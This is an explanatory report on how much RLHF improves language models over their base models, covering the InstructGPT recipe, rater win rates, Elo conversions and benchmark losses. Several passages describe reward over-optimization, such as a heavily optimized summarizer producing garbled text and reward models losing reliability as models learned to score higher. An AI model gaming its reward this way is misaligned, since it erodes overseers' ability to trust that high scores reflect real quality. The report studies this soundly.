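# Does RLHF Make Language Models More Useful? Measuring the Gain over Base Models

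## Base models, RLHF and three ways a tuned model can be better

A large language model starts out as a base model, a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. One stage of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's outputs and developers tune the model towards the kind of output people prefer.

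OpenAI used RLHF to turn its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) concluded that tuning language models on human preferences "significantly improves their behavior on a wide range of tasks". By this they meant that the model does more of what its user intends, which they summarized as being helpful, honest and harmless. They measured improvement mainly by hiring people to rate outputs. They added that much work remained on safety and reliability, and that they had fitted the model to the preferences of one particular group of people, not to human values in general.

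How far the claim holds depends on what counts as better, and on what one compares the tuned model with.

### One request, two models

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, Lambert (2026) gives two models the same unfinished sentence, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then names the governor of Florida and goes on to an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and some facts about the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, replies in two sentences that Bush was president in 2006 and held office from January 2001 to January 2009. Both outputs contain the right answer, but the base model had no training that would make it stop there.

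A direct question can go worse. Asked for the capital of France, a base model may go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because questions in ordinary text often come in lists. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, also in French, and InstructGPT wrote the story. (They picked the prompts to make the point, but not the outputs.)

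### The InstructGPT recipe

The first step was supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom it called labellers, and had them write good answers to about 13,000 prompts. Some prompts came from customers of its API and some from the labellers themselves. The team then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. SFT has the same objective as pretraining, predicting the next token, but the text to predict is now an assistant's answer.

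For the second step the team took a set of 33,000 prompts, sampled between four and nine outputs for each, and had a labeller rank them. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one sitting yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. The team used the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt x and an output y and returns a single number r(x, y). If the labeller preferred output y_w to output y_l, the loss for that pair is

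$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression inside the logarithm is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a labeller picks y_w. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 in favour of y_w gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. This formula is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise choices into strengths. It depends only on the gap between scores, so the scores have no natural zero. The team averaged the loss over all the pairs in a ranking, and then over all the rankings. Training lowers the loss by pushing the scores of chosen outputs above those of rejected ones.

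The formula does not include whether an answer is true or whether it worked when somebody used it. The reward will partly track facts if labellers check them, but it will also track a confident tone if that sways them. The labellers' preferences are also a noisy target, since they agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

The third step is reinforcement learning. The SFT model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The team used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. The reward model is reliable only for text resembling what labellers ranked, so unrestricted training would find outputs that score well but that no person would like. To prevent this, the team subtracted a penalty from the reward. At each token, the penalty depends on how much more probable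 the token has become than it was under the SFT model. Averaged over the model's own outputs, it equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A stronger penalty keeps the model closer to the SFT model but limits how much it can change to increase its reward.

For the main InstructGPT models, this step also included updates on ordinary pretraining text, to limit the "alignment tax", the drop in performance that RLHF had caused on some standard language tasks. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

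Two later methods are easy to confuse with RLHF. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the same kind of preference pairs but needs no separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the reinforcement learning but replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether the final answer is correct or whether a program passes its tests. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that RLVR can do without the KL penalty because such a check stays accurate however much training changes the model.

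DPO is closely related to RLHF because it also learns from preferences, so its results help in judging RLHF. RLVR learns from verifiable rewards, so its gains are evidence about a different kind of training. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) says that preference tuning "shapes taste well and correctness poorly" and that projects built on verifiable rewards often skip it.

### Ability, access and presentation

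An ability gain means that the tuned model solves tasks the base model could not solve however anyone prompted or sampled it. Suppose a base model fails a geometry problem ten thousand times, under every prompt its testers can devise, and the tuned version solves it one time in five. Real ability gains are hard to establish because testers cannot try every prompt. There is also reason to doubt that reinforcement learning alone produces many of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a model that never samples a correct answer gets no reward to learn from. SFT does not have this limit, since a demonstration can contain text the base model would never have written.

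With an access gain, the tuned model does by default what the base model did only with careful prompting or over many attempts. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT what a list in a short piece of code was for. The GPT-3 output they print is a row of multiple-choice options, but they note that GPT-3 answered the question about half the time. InstructGPT answered such questions reliably, though the answer they print is not quite correct.

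In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of the base model Olmo-3-7B's response as a full stop with a blank line, then "Okay". This raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 42% to 78% without changing any weights. The version trained with reinforcement learning (RLVR) scored 75%, so on that test the base model already had the ability that the training appeared to add.

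Access can still be very useful. If a model is right in 1% of independent attempts, a hundred attempts will produce at least one correct answer about 63% of the time, but someone then has to find it.

A presentation gain means that people prefer the outputs for their length, formatting or tone, while the content is no better. Lambert prints two answers to a question about sleeping better. One is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a dark, quiet room. The other is a long plan with headings, numbered steps and a closing rule in bold. The plan also includes advice that the sentence lacks, such as getting morning light, so a vote for it would reflect both content and presentation. If the plan contained only the same three tips under headings, any extra votes would be presentation gain. Lambert would object to calling such a gain empty, because style affects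 how well a reader takes information in. That seems right, and it is a reason to measure presentation separately rather than ignore it.

People who build these systems disagree about the mix. Lambert has long defended an "elicitation" view, on which post-training mostly draws out what the model learned in pretraining. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when its developers redid the post-training and left most of the pretraining alone. The increase shows that post-training matters, but it could come from new abilities or from better access to existing ones. Lambert now expects the view to hold mainly for lighter post-training, and less for frontier models, whose developers use a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning.

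### The choice of baseline

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with plain GPT-3, with GPT-3 given a prefix of examples that put it into an instruction-following mode, and with their own SFT model. The gap over plain GPT-3 includes all the gains from tuning, even those in cases where GPT-3 had the answer but continued with a list instead. The gap over prompted GPT-3 excludes whatever part of the access gain a good prefix can supply. Only the gap over the SFT model isolates what the reward model and reinforcement learning added.

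The strength of a prompted baseline also depends on its prompt. The search for the GPT-3 prefix used in the InstructGPT study was brief. Two of the authors each spent an hour working with GPT-3, and they kept the prefix whose outputs the reward model scored highest. The choice of test prompts can bias the comparison too. Many of the study's prompts came from customers who were writing for early InstructGPT models. The authors recognised that this was probably unfair to GPT-3, so they also evaluated the models on prompts written for GPT-3.

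These effects can be large. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba, on five mathematics benchmarks. With the same weights throughout, it averaged 38.2% when given the bare question, 23.8% with four worked examples before the question, and 0.0% in a conversation template borrowed from another developer's model. If a developer began reinforcement learning from that template and reported scores before and after, the reported gain would include recovery of the accuracy lost by using the template.

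### Two problems of attribution

InstructGPT went through one round of SFT and then RLHF. Assistants released today have usually had much more post-training, so comparing one with its base model measures the combined effect of all that training.

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe an eight-stage training recipe from Amazon: SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding and instruction following, then three stages for agents that use tools, and finally RLHF. They compared the model after RLHF with the checkpoint just before it on Arena-Hard v2, where a language model judges answers to open-ended prompts. RLHF raised the win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. The other benchmarks monitored during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points. The earlier instruction-following stage had raised the score on a test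 of multi-turn conversation from 31.1 to 55.8. Attributing the whole difference between the finished model and its base to RLHF would wrongly include that gain.

The RLHF gains were measured by a judge's preferences, so some of them may reflect presentation, although the training penalised over-long answers. Chang and colleagues also found that instruction-following training produced larger gains after the reasoning stage than directly after SFT, so part of a stage's apparent gain comes from the stages before it.

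Other developers' models have no pair of successive checkpoints with only RLHF between them, so the gain from RLHF can't be measured by subtracting one checkpoint's score from the other's. The *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) recipe combines RLHF reward models, automatic verifiers and task-success signals in one optimization stage. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training an "alignment expert" and an agentic expert separately, then merging them by distillation, in which a student model learns to match its teachers' token probabilities on text the student has written. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists the same way.

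The other problem is with the base model. Many developers now add a phase called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. Its data is more specialised than web text and, by the working definition in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), often includes text formatted as instructions. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) say they put instruction data and reasoning traces into this phase to prepare the model for post-training. For coding models, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports midtraining on hundreds of billions of tokens of agentic and other long-context data.

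The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a controlled experiment on adding instruction data to pretraining. From one checkpoint of a 1.9-billion-parameter model, the developers ran two versions of the last part of pretraining, identical except that one included 7% instruction data. The model trained with instruction data scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (51.2 against 43.8), and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (28.9 against 12.8), but lower on HellaSwag, which tests sentence completion (57.8 against 63.2). Both models would usually be called base models, so an assistant's measured gain would depend on which one it was built on.

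The two-token experiment on Olmo has a similar explanation. Wang and colleagues noticed that "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's midtraining data. When they retrained the model on a smaller midtraining mix with "okay" changed to "chicken" throughout, starting the response with "Chicken" gave 37.2% on MATH-500, up from 2.4%. At least some of the reasoning that a short cue draws out of this base model therefore comes from examples its developers put in the training data.

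Counting every post-training stage as RLHF overstates RLHF's effect, while comparing against a base model that has already trained on assistant-like text understates the total effect of post-training.

It is hard to tell which base models were trained without instruction data or other models' outputs. When Liu and colleagues gave base models questions with no template, the Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate of those tested, and the researchers judged it "nearly pure". *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) traces the Qwen behaviour to pretraining data that included question-answer pairs written by earlier, instruction-tuned Qwen models. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) lists Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 as free of instruction data. But *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) cautions that nobody can rule out training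 on other models' outputs for recent base models such as Llama, and it treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as cleaner.

In its *Trinity Large* announcement, Arcee AI states that most "base" releases include some instruction data, and it offers TrueBase, a checkpoint with none. However, TrueBase stops at 10 trillion training tokens, while the company's regular base model continued to 17 trillion. TrueBase also lacks the usual final lowering of the learning rate, so the two differ in more than instruction data. For some tuned models, the base model isn't available at all. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba never released the one for Qwen 3 32B.

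## What human raters prefer when they compare outputs

The best-known early evidence for RLHF came from human raters. Researchers showed them two or more outputs for the same prompt, asked which was better, and reported how often the tuned model won. OpenAI and Anthropic published three such studies between 2020 and 2022. The studies covered different tasks and used different baselines, so their win rates aren't directly comparable.

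### Summaries of Reddit posts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried RLHF on a single task, summarizing Reddit posts. They used posts whose writers had added a "TL;DR", or short summary, and first trained models to imitate these summaries. About 80 contractors then compared pairs of summaries. The team trained a reward model on the contractors' choices and tuned the summarizers to score higher on it.

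Labellers chose between a model's summary of a post and the one the poster had written. They preferred the summary from a 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned on human feedback 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times as large.

Both models had already learned to summarize, so this gap doesn't include the easy gain from getting a text predictor to attempt the task. But the supervised model had learned from summaries written by Reddit users, and OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, says these are not of the highest possible quality. It also says the team did not try spending a similar budget on good demonstrations and training a model to imitate them, because of the cost. Some of the advantage may therefore come from paying for better data, which could also have helped a supervised model.

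Labellers also tended to prefer longer summaries, and the tuned models ended up writing summaries as long as the limit allowed. The team used a logistic regression to estimate how labellers would have voted if the summaries had been equally long. Most of the preference remained after this adjustment. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the win rate over the posters' summaries fell from 70% to 65%, and length accounted for about a third of the gap between the feedback-tuned and supervised models. The gain due to length isn't only a gain in presentation, because a longer summary can cover more of the post.

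The team also varied the KL penalty to see how far they could optimize a model for reward before people stopped liking the results. With enough optimization, the summaries got worse. When a 28-year-old wondered in a post whether it was too late to take up gymnastics, a heavily optimized model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". A high reward is therefore weak evidence of quality, and new human judgments of the finished model's outputs are much better evidence.

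Others have since reproduced the basic result on open models, with GPT-3.5 as the judge instead of humans. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports gains that grew with model size across three Pythia models, each trained with four random seeds.

### InstructGPT and its baselines

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to the range of requests made by OpenAI's customers. The test set held 3,196 prompts, fewer than two per customer on average, and none of those customers had contributed to the training data. Labellers rated each output from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it followed the instruction or made things up, and then ranked the outputs for that prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used the 175-billion-parameter SFT model as the baseline for comparison because its performance was near the middle of the group.

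Labellers ranked the RLHF models highest, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with the instruction-following prefix, and plain GPT-3. Among models with 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points) and to prompted GPT-3 71% of the time (±4). They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, with or without the prefix.

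The small model is very unlikely to have known more than one over a hundred times its size. The labellers must have preferred its output for another reason, most plausibly that it did what the prompt asked. This fits OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which describes the training as something that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to reach by prompting. In this report's terms, that is mostly an access gain.

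The team checked whether the result depended on the labellers who had supplied the training data. They hired a second group from the same vendors, who had produced no training data and had not gone through the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The team also split its training labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. So the preferences carried over to similar contractors, though OpenAI said that broader groups of users needed more study.

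The team also compared the models on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, although the main InstructGPT models did slightly worse at the larger sizes. It left the prefix out of this test because customers had already worded these prompts to suit GPT-3. For the same reason, the test is a useful check on the 85% figure.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether instruction tuning on public datasets would work as well. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of language tasks with instructions attached. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time (±4 for both). On the 1-to-7 scale, the FLAN and T0 models scored about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, and below the SFT model. The SFT model was trained on only about 13,000 prompts, so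 the content of the examples evidently mattered more than the number.

In closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a supplied text, the answer should contain only information from the input. Labellers found invented information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs on these tasks and in 21% of InstructGPT's. This result measures content more directly than any ranking does. Labellers had the source text, so they could judge this well, and better formatting would not explain the difference. However, only about 12% of the test prompts were closed-domain, and the study pooled model sizes for this kind of measurement because the samples were small.

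### From win rates to distances

Win rates don't add. A model that beats one opponent 85% of the time and another 71% of the time is not "14 points closer" to the second in any useful sense, because each extra point is harder to win as the rate nears 100%. The Bradley–Terry model, which the reward model applies to single outputs, can also give each language model a single strength, and on that scale differences do add. If raters prefer model A to model B with probability p, the gap between their strengths a and b is

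$$a - b = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is the log-odds of a win. The Elo scale, borrowed from chess, is the same thing in other units: multiply the log-odds by 400/ln 10, or about 174. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one.

| 175B InstructGPT against | Win rate | Log-odds | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% | 1.73 | 301 |
| GPT-3 with prefix | 71% | 0.90 | 156 |
| SFT model | 73.4% | 1.02 | 176 |
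| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 78% | 1.27 | 220 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 79% | 1.32 | 230 |

The prefix came from only a brief search, but on this scale it raised GPT-3 by 0.84, which is 48% of the gap to InstructGPT. Given the margins of error in the two win rates, that share could be anywhere from about a third to three fifths if the errors are independent. Under this model, labellers would have preferred prompted GPT-3 to plain GPT-3 about 70% of the time.

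The calculation also assumes that each model has a single strength that holds for every prompt and rater, and that the two comparisons used similar prompts and raters. Researchers usually assume that annotators' choices follow such a probability model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes this assumption as idealized and sets out to assess how far real annotators meet it.

The InstructGPT results allow a rough test of the assumption that each model has a single strength. InstructGPT won 73.4% of comparisons against the SFT model, while the FLAN model won 29.8% and the T0 model 26.8% against the same baseline. Under that assumption, adding up the log-odds predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time and the T0 model 88%. It won 78% and 79%, well outside the margins of error, so the assumption does not hold here. A likely reason is that the models are good at different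 things, which one number per model can't capture. The FLAN and T0 datasets consist largely of tasks that are easy to score automatically, and a model trained on them may do well on a classification prompt and badly on a story.

In the table, InstructGPT beat the SFT model slightly more often than it beat prompted GPT-3, which would put the SFT model a little below prompted GPT-3. The team reported the opposite order. The intervals overlap, so this may be chance, but it is another reason to treat "nearly half" as a rough figure.

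Raters preferred the RLHF model to the SFT model 73.4% of the time. This comparison isolates the effect of the reward model and reinforcement learning. The preference is substantial, but well below the 85% people usually quote.

Ties are a further difficulty, because the simple Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for them. OpenAI encouraged its labellers to tie outputs of similar quality. The way ties are counted can change a win rate considerably. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) had three non-experts compare 150 pairs of outputs without knowing which model had written which. Each pair had one output from a model before a round of reinforcement learning and one from the same model afterwards. The later version won 50.7% of the comparisons and lost 8.7%, and the rest were ties. Its win rate is 85% if ties are excluded and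 71% if each tie counts as half a win. These happen to match the two InstructGPT figures, but here they differ only because of how ties are counted.

That experiment provides little evidence about RLHF itself, because the starting model had already been through post-training and the reward used no human preference data. The reward came from written criteria, a language model's overall mark and automatic checks. Recent human comparisons between a base model and its own RLHF-tuned version are hard to find, so the argument still relies heavily on the 2022 numbers.

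### Raters who hold the conversation

Anthropic put raters in a position closer to that of a user in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), published the same year as InstructGPT. Crowdworkers brought their own requests to a model and held a conversation with it. At every turn they saw two responses and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from there. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. To compare two models, it had each write one of the two responses and converted the resulting win rates into Elo scores.

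The baseline was also unusual. It was a 52-billion-parameter model trained through context distillation to behave as though its prompt always contained sample dialogues with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Bai and colleagues say it performed about as well as the plain model given those dialogues, and they did no separate supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. Their comparison is therefore close to one between RLHF and a prompted base model, and the baseline already included the easy gain from making the model behave like an assistant at all.

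Crowdworkers still clearly preferred the RLHF models. Their favorites came from an "online" procedure, in which Anthropic collected new comparisons on its latest models roughly every week and retrained. Because those models also had somewhat more data and better training settings, the team ran a controlled comparison with equal amounts of data and identical settings. Crowdworkers again preferred the version trained on a mixture that included the newer comparisons. However, the size of the improvement, measured by Elo scores from crowdworkers' comparisons, did not match the reward models' predictions. As with the gymnastics summary, the reward had become less reliable as the models learned to score higher on it.

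The Elo gap between two models also depends on the prompts, the raters and the sampling method. The gaps between context-distilled models of different sizes were smaller than Anthropic had found for similar prompted models in earlier work. Bai and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in how they sampled text from the models. They add that the workers might also have changed, or come to expect more after months of talking mostly to better models.

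For the study, Anthropic hired professional writers to compose good conversations between a person and an assistant, then removed the last response from each and had its models write a replacement. For each prompt it generated 17 responses and used the median, as ranked by its own reward model. Crowdworkers preferred the helpful-and-harmless model's responses to the writers' about 57% of the time, a lead of only about 49 Elo points. The study's more detailed account reports 56% for this model and 51% for a model trained for helpfulness alone.

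Those two figures did not fit the Elo scores from the ordinary conversations. Bai and colleagues suspected that the writers' prompts differed from what crowdworkers usually asked, so they drew the writers' level on their chart as a wide band. They also warned against treating the comparison as a measure of real-world performance. They considered many of the prompts common, open-ended "softball questions" and thought few people would get much practical value from asking for help in these ways. The writers were also not always at their best. One who was asked to explain fracking began by admitting to not knowing exactly how it works. The researchers expected their models to fall well short of what a capable human assistant could offer over chat.

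### The tasks behind an average

Ouyang and colleagues wrote of improvement on "a wide range of tasks". A win rate is an average over prompts, so it matters which tasks the prompts contained. Labellers sorted the prompts used for the reward model by type:

| Type of request | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generation (stories, emails and other new text) | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
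| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Question answering from a supplied text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |

Generation and brainstorming make up about 57% of the requests. These requests have many acceptable answers, so a reader's opinion is a sensible measure of quality and often the only one available. A base model's tendency to continue the prompt also hurts its performance most on these requests.

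An overall win rate of 85% could include very different results on the smaller categories. Classification, question answering from a supplied text, and extraction together account for 8% of the mix. If the test prompts followed the same mix, a model could lose every one of those comparisons and still reach 85% overall by winning about 92% of the rest. Nothing suggests InstructGPT did that, and its lower rate of invented facts is evidence against it. But showing an improvement on each kind of task requires a separate result for each, and a benchmark score is a better measure for tasks with checkable answers.

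The mix also reflected who was using OpenAI's models at the time. The prompts came from people trying models out in OpenAI's Playground, a web interface, not from applications running on the API. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted users from a waiting list that had started with its employees and their contacts. About 96% of the data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues, writing before chatbots had a mass audience, point out that OpenAI's customers were not representative of everyone who used language models.

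Within those limits, the votes support a broad claim, because customers' requests were varied and mostly open-ended, and labellers usually thought the tuned model served customers better. The FLAN and T0 models, which were tuned on academic tasks, lost in this comparison, though such models might have won on an academic test.

### What a labeller can judge

The labellers who compared InstructGPT's outputs had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what customers wanted. They marked the intent as unclear for 7.9% of the test prompts. Even when a request seemed clear, only the customer knew whether a drafted email was sent or a list of ideas was useful. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own requests, but they did so as part of their job, and few had a real problem that the answer would solve.

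The instructions also influenced which outputs labellers preferred. While collecting training data, OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first. For the final evaluation, it told them that truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more on most tasks, so InstructGPT was judged by a different standard from the one it had been trained on. OpenAI also told labellers to count long, rambling answers as unhelpful, which should have limited the reward for padding. In borderline cases, though, labellers were to choose the output they would rather receive "from a customer assistant". That is a fair way to judge an assistant, but it favours answers written in the style of one, which plain GPT-3 had not been trained to produce.

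Labellers often disagreed with one another. The OpenAI labellers who produced the training data agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and the second group agreed on 77.3%. In the summarization study, even the researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who were not selected for agreement, agreed with its researchers on about 63% of comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each.

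The rate at which labellers agree gives a rough estimate of how often a single vote goes against the majority. Suppose every pair has an answer that most labellers would choose, and each labeller picks it independently with probability q. Two labellers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². For an agreement rate of 73%, q is about 0.84, so roughly one vote in six goes against the majority. This calculation uses the same q for every pair, but real pairs vary in difficulty, and many disagreements are surely over outputs that are about equally good.

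Random disagreement of this kind pulls win rates towards 50% rather than inflating the tuned model's advantage, and a large enough sample will average out the rest of its effect. But if nearly all the labellers are a little too fond of long answers or a confident manner, more votes will only measure that shared bias more precisely. The second group of labellers would not have exposed it either, because OpenAI recruited them through the same vendors to do the same job.

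Raters who don't look things up may not notice factual errors. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred responses with web addresses that did not work, which they could have checked with a click.

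## Scores on tasks with right answers before and after tuning

Benchmarks have answer keys, so they can reveal factual errors that raters may miss. Developers can give a base model and its tuned version the same questions and compare the scores. But the scores depend heavily on how testers prompt each model and how they interpret its answers.

A zero-shot prompt contains only the question and perhaps an instruction, while a few-shot prompt also includes some solved examples that show the model what kind of answer to give. If tuning raises the zero-shot score but not the few-shot score, it probably made an ability the base model already had easier to use, because a few examples had the same effect.

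### What InstructGPT lost

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on public datasets as well as on customers' prompts. SQuAD 2.0 contains questions about a paragraph, including some that can't be answered from it. DROP contains questions that require counting or comparison, such as which age group in a town was the second largest. The team also tested the models on HellaSwag and on translating French sentences into English. The table gives the scores at 175 billion parameters. The "RLHF only" model was trained without the updates on pretraining text that the main InstructGPT models received.

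| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
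| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

These losses are the alignment tax, but RLHF did not cause all of them. On zero-shot DROP, SFT accounts for almost 12 of the 14 points lost. Four solved examples brought the SFT model back to GPT-3's level, so SFT had probably changed how the model answered without reducing its ability. On SQuAD, RLHF took a further 14 points off the SFT model's score, with or without examples, so the model had either lost some ability or learned a way of answering that four examples couldn't correct.

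The scoring makes it plausible that the RLHF-only model lost points because of a habit of answering in full sentences. For HellaSwag, the model wrote nothing, and the team compared the probabilities it gave to the listed endings. For the other three tests, the model wrote an answer, which the team cut off at the first line break. The RLHF-only model lost about 4 points against GPT-3 on zero-shot HellaSwag and between 14 and 21 on the others. SQuAD and DROP use an F1 score, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with the reference answer relative to the length of both. If the reference answer is "25 to 44" and a model writes "Residents aged 25 to 44 ranked second", three of its seven words match, and the correct answer scores only 60 out of 100, even though labellers may well prefer the full sentence.

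To reduce the losses, the team added a term to the quantity that reinforcement learning maximizes:

$$E\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{\text{pretraining text}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

Here π is the model in training. The first part is the reward minus the KL penalty, whose strength is β. The second part, weighted by γ, rewards the model for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well. In trials on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a γ of 20 or more reversed the losses on SQuAD and DROP. Raising β to a hundred times its default did not reverse them and sharply reduced the reward. This is probably because the KL penalty applies only to the model's answers to customers' prompts, which seldom resemble a reading test, while pretraining text covers nearly everything.

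The remedy only partly worked. InstructGPT matched GPT-3 on few-shot SQuAD and beat it on HellaSwag, but it stayed 3 to 5 points behind on translation and recovered little on zero-shot DROP. The extra updates also doubled the training time. A small model trained for twice as long started with SQuAD and DROP scores above GPT-3's, but they drifted slightly below.

Adding the pretraining updates made little difference to labellers' preferences, though the models with and without them were 18 points apart on few-shot SQuAD. Few customers asked questions about a supplied text, which is the task SQuAD tests, so a large loss there would barely change an overall win rate.

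Some scores rose after tuning. On RTE, a set of 277 questions about whether a passage supports a conclusion, InstructGPT scored 66.8% and GPT-3 scored 56.3% when the prompt contained no worked examples (zero-shot). The gap was wider when examples were included.

### Anthropic's larger and smaller models

Bai and colleagues asked whether alignment training makes models less capable and, for large models, answered "an almost-categorical no". RLHF lowered small models' average accuracy across seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, it raised the zero-shot average and left the few-shot average about the same. The large RLHF models beat their base models on every test except TriviaQA.

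The benefit vanished once the prompt contained examples, so it looks like an access gain. Bai and colleagues' result on programming has a similar explanation. They took models already tuned on code and gave them RLHF that included no code, and scores on a set of Python exercises went up. They attributed the increase to better instruction following in general.

Two details make the effect of model size harder to interpret. The feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited models of that size best. The multiple-choice prompts also listed the answer options, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

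Anthropic's result seems to contradict OpenAI's, since GPT-3 was larger than any of Anthropic's models and its scores still fell after tuning. The choice of tests explains at least part of the difference. Most of Anthropic's tests were multiple-choice, while OpenAI's scores fell most on tests where the model had to write the answer. Bai and colleagues warned that RLHF narrows the range of text a model is likely to produce, so a rigid test format may fall outside that range.

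### GPT-4's exam results

In 2023 OpenAI ran the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams on GPT-4 before and after post-training. The average was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Single exams moved much more, 13 of them up and 15 down:

| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% | +8 |
| US National Chemistry Olympiad, local round | 60 | 51.7% | 63.3% | +7 |
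| AMC 12 (mathematics competition) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% | +3 |
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% | −3 |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% | −4 |
| MKSAP (medical self-assessment) | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | −34 |

These scores don't establish that RLHF made GPT-4 better at chemistry or worse at economics, because most of the exams are short. On a 60-question exam with a score near 55%, chance alone gives a standard error of about 6 points. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, none of the 28 changes reaches twice its standard error. The noise is probably smaller than this assumes, because both models answered the same questions. A few of the changes may therefore be real, but the table doesn't show which ones.

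The average also gives a 25-question test the same weight as one with 1,080. Weighting every question equally turns the tuned model's gain of 0.3 points into a loss of 0.2, or seven fewer correct answers than the base model out of 3,338. Both differences are close to zero.

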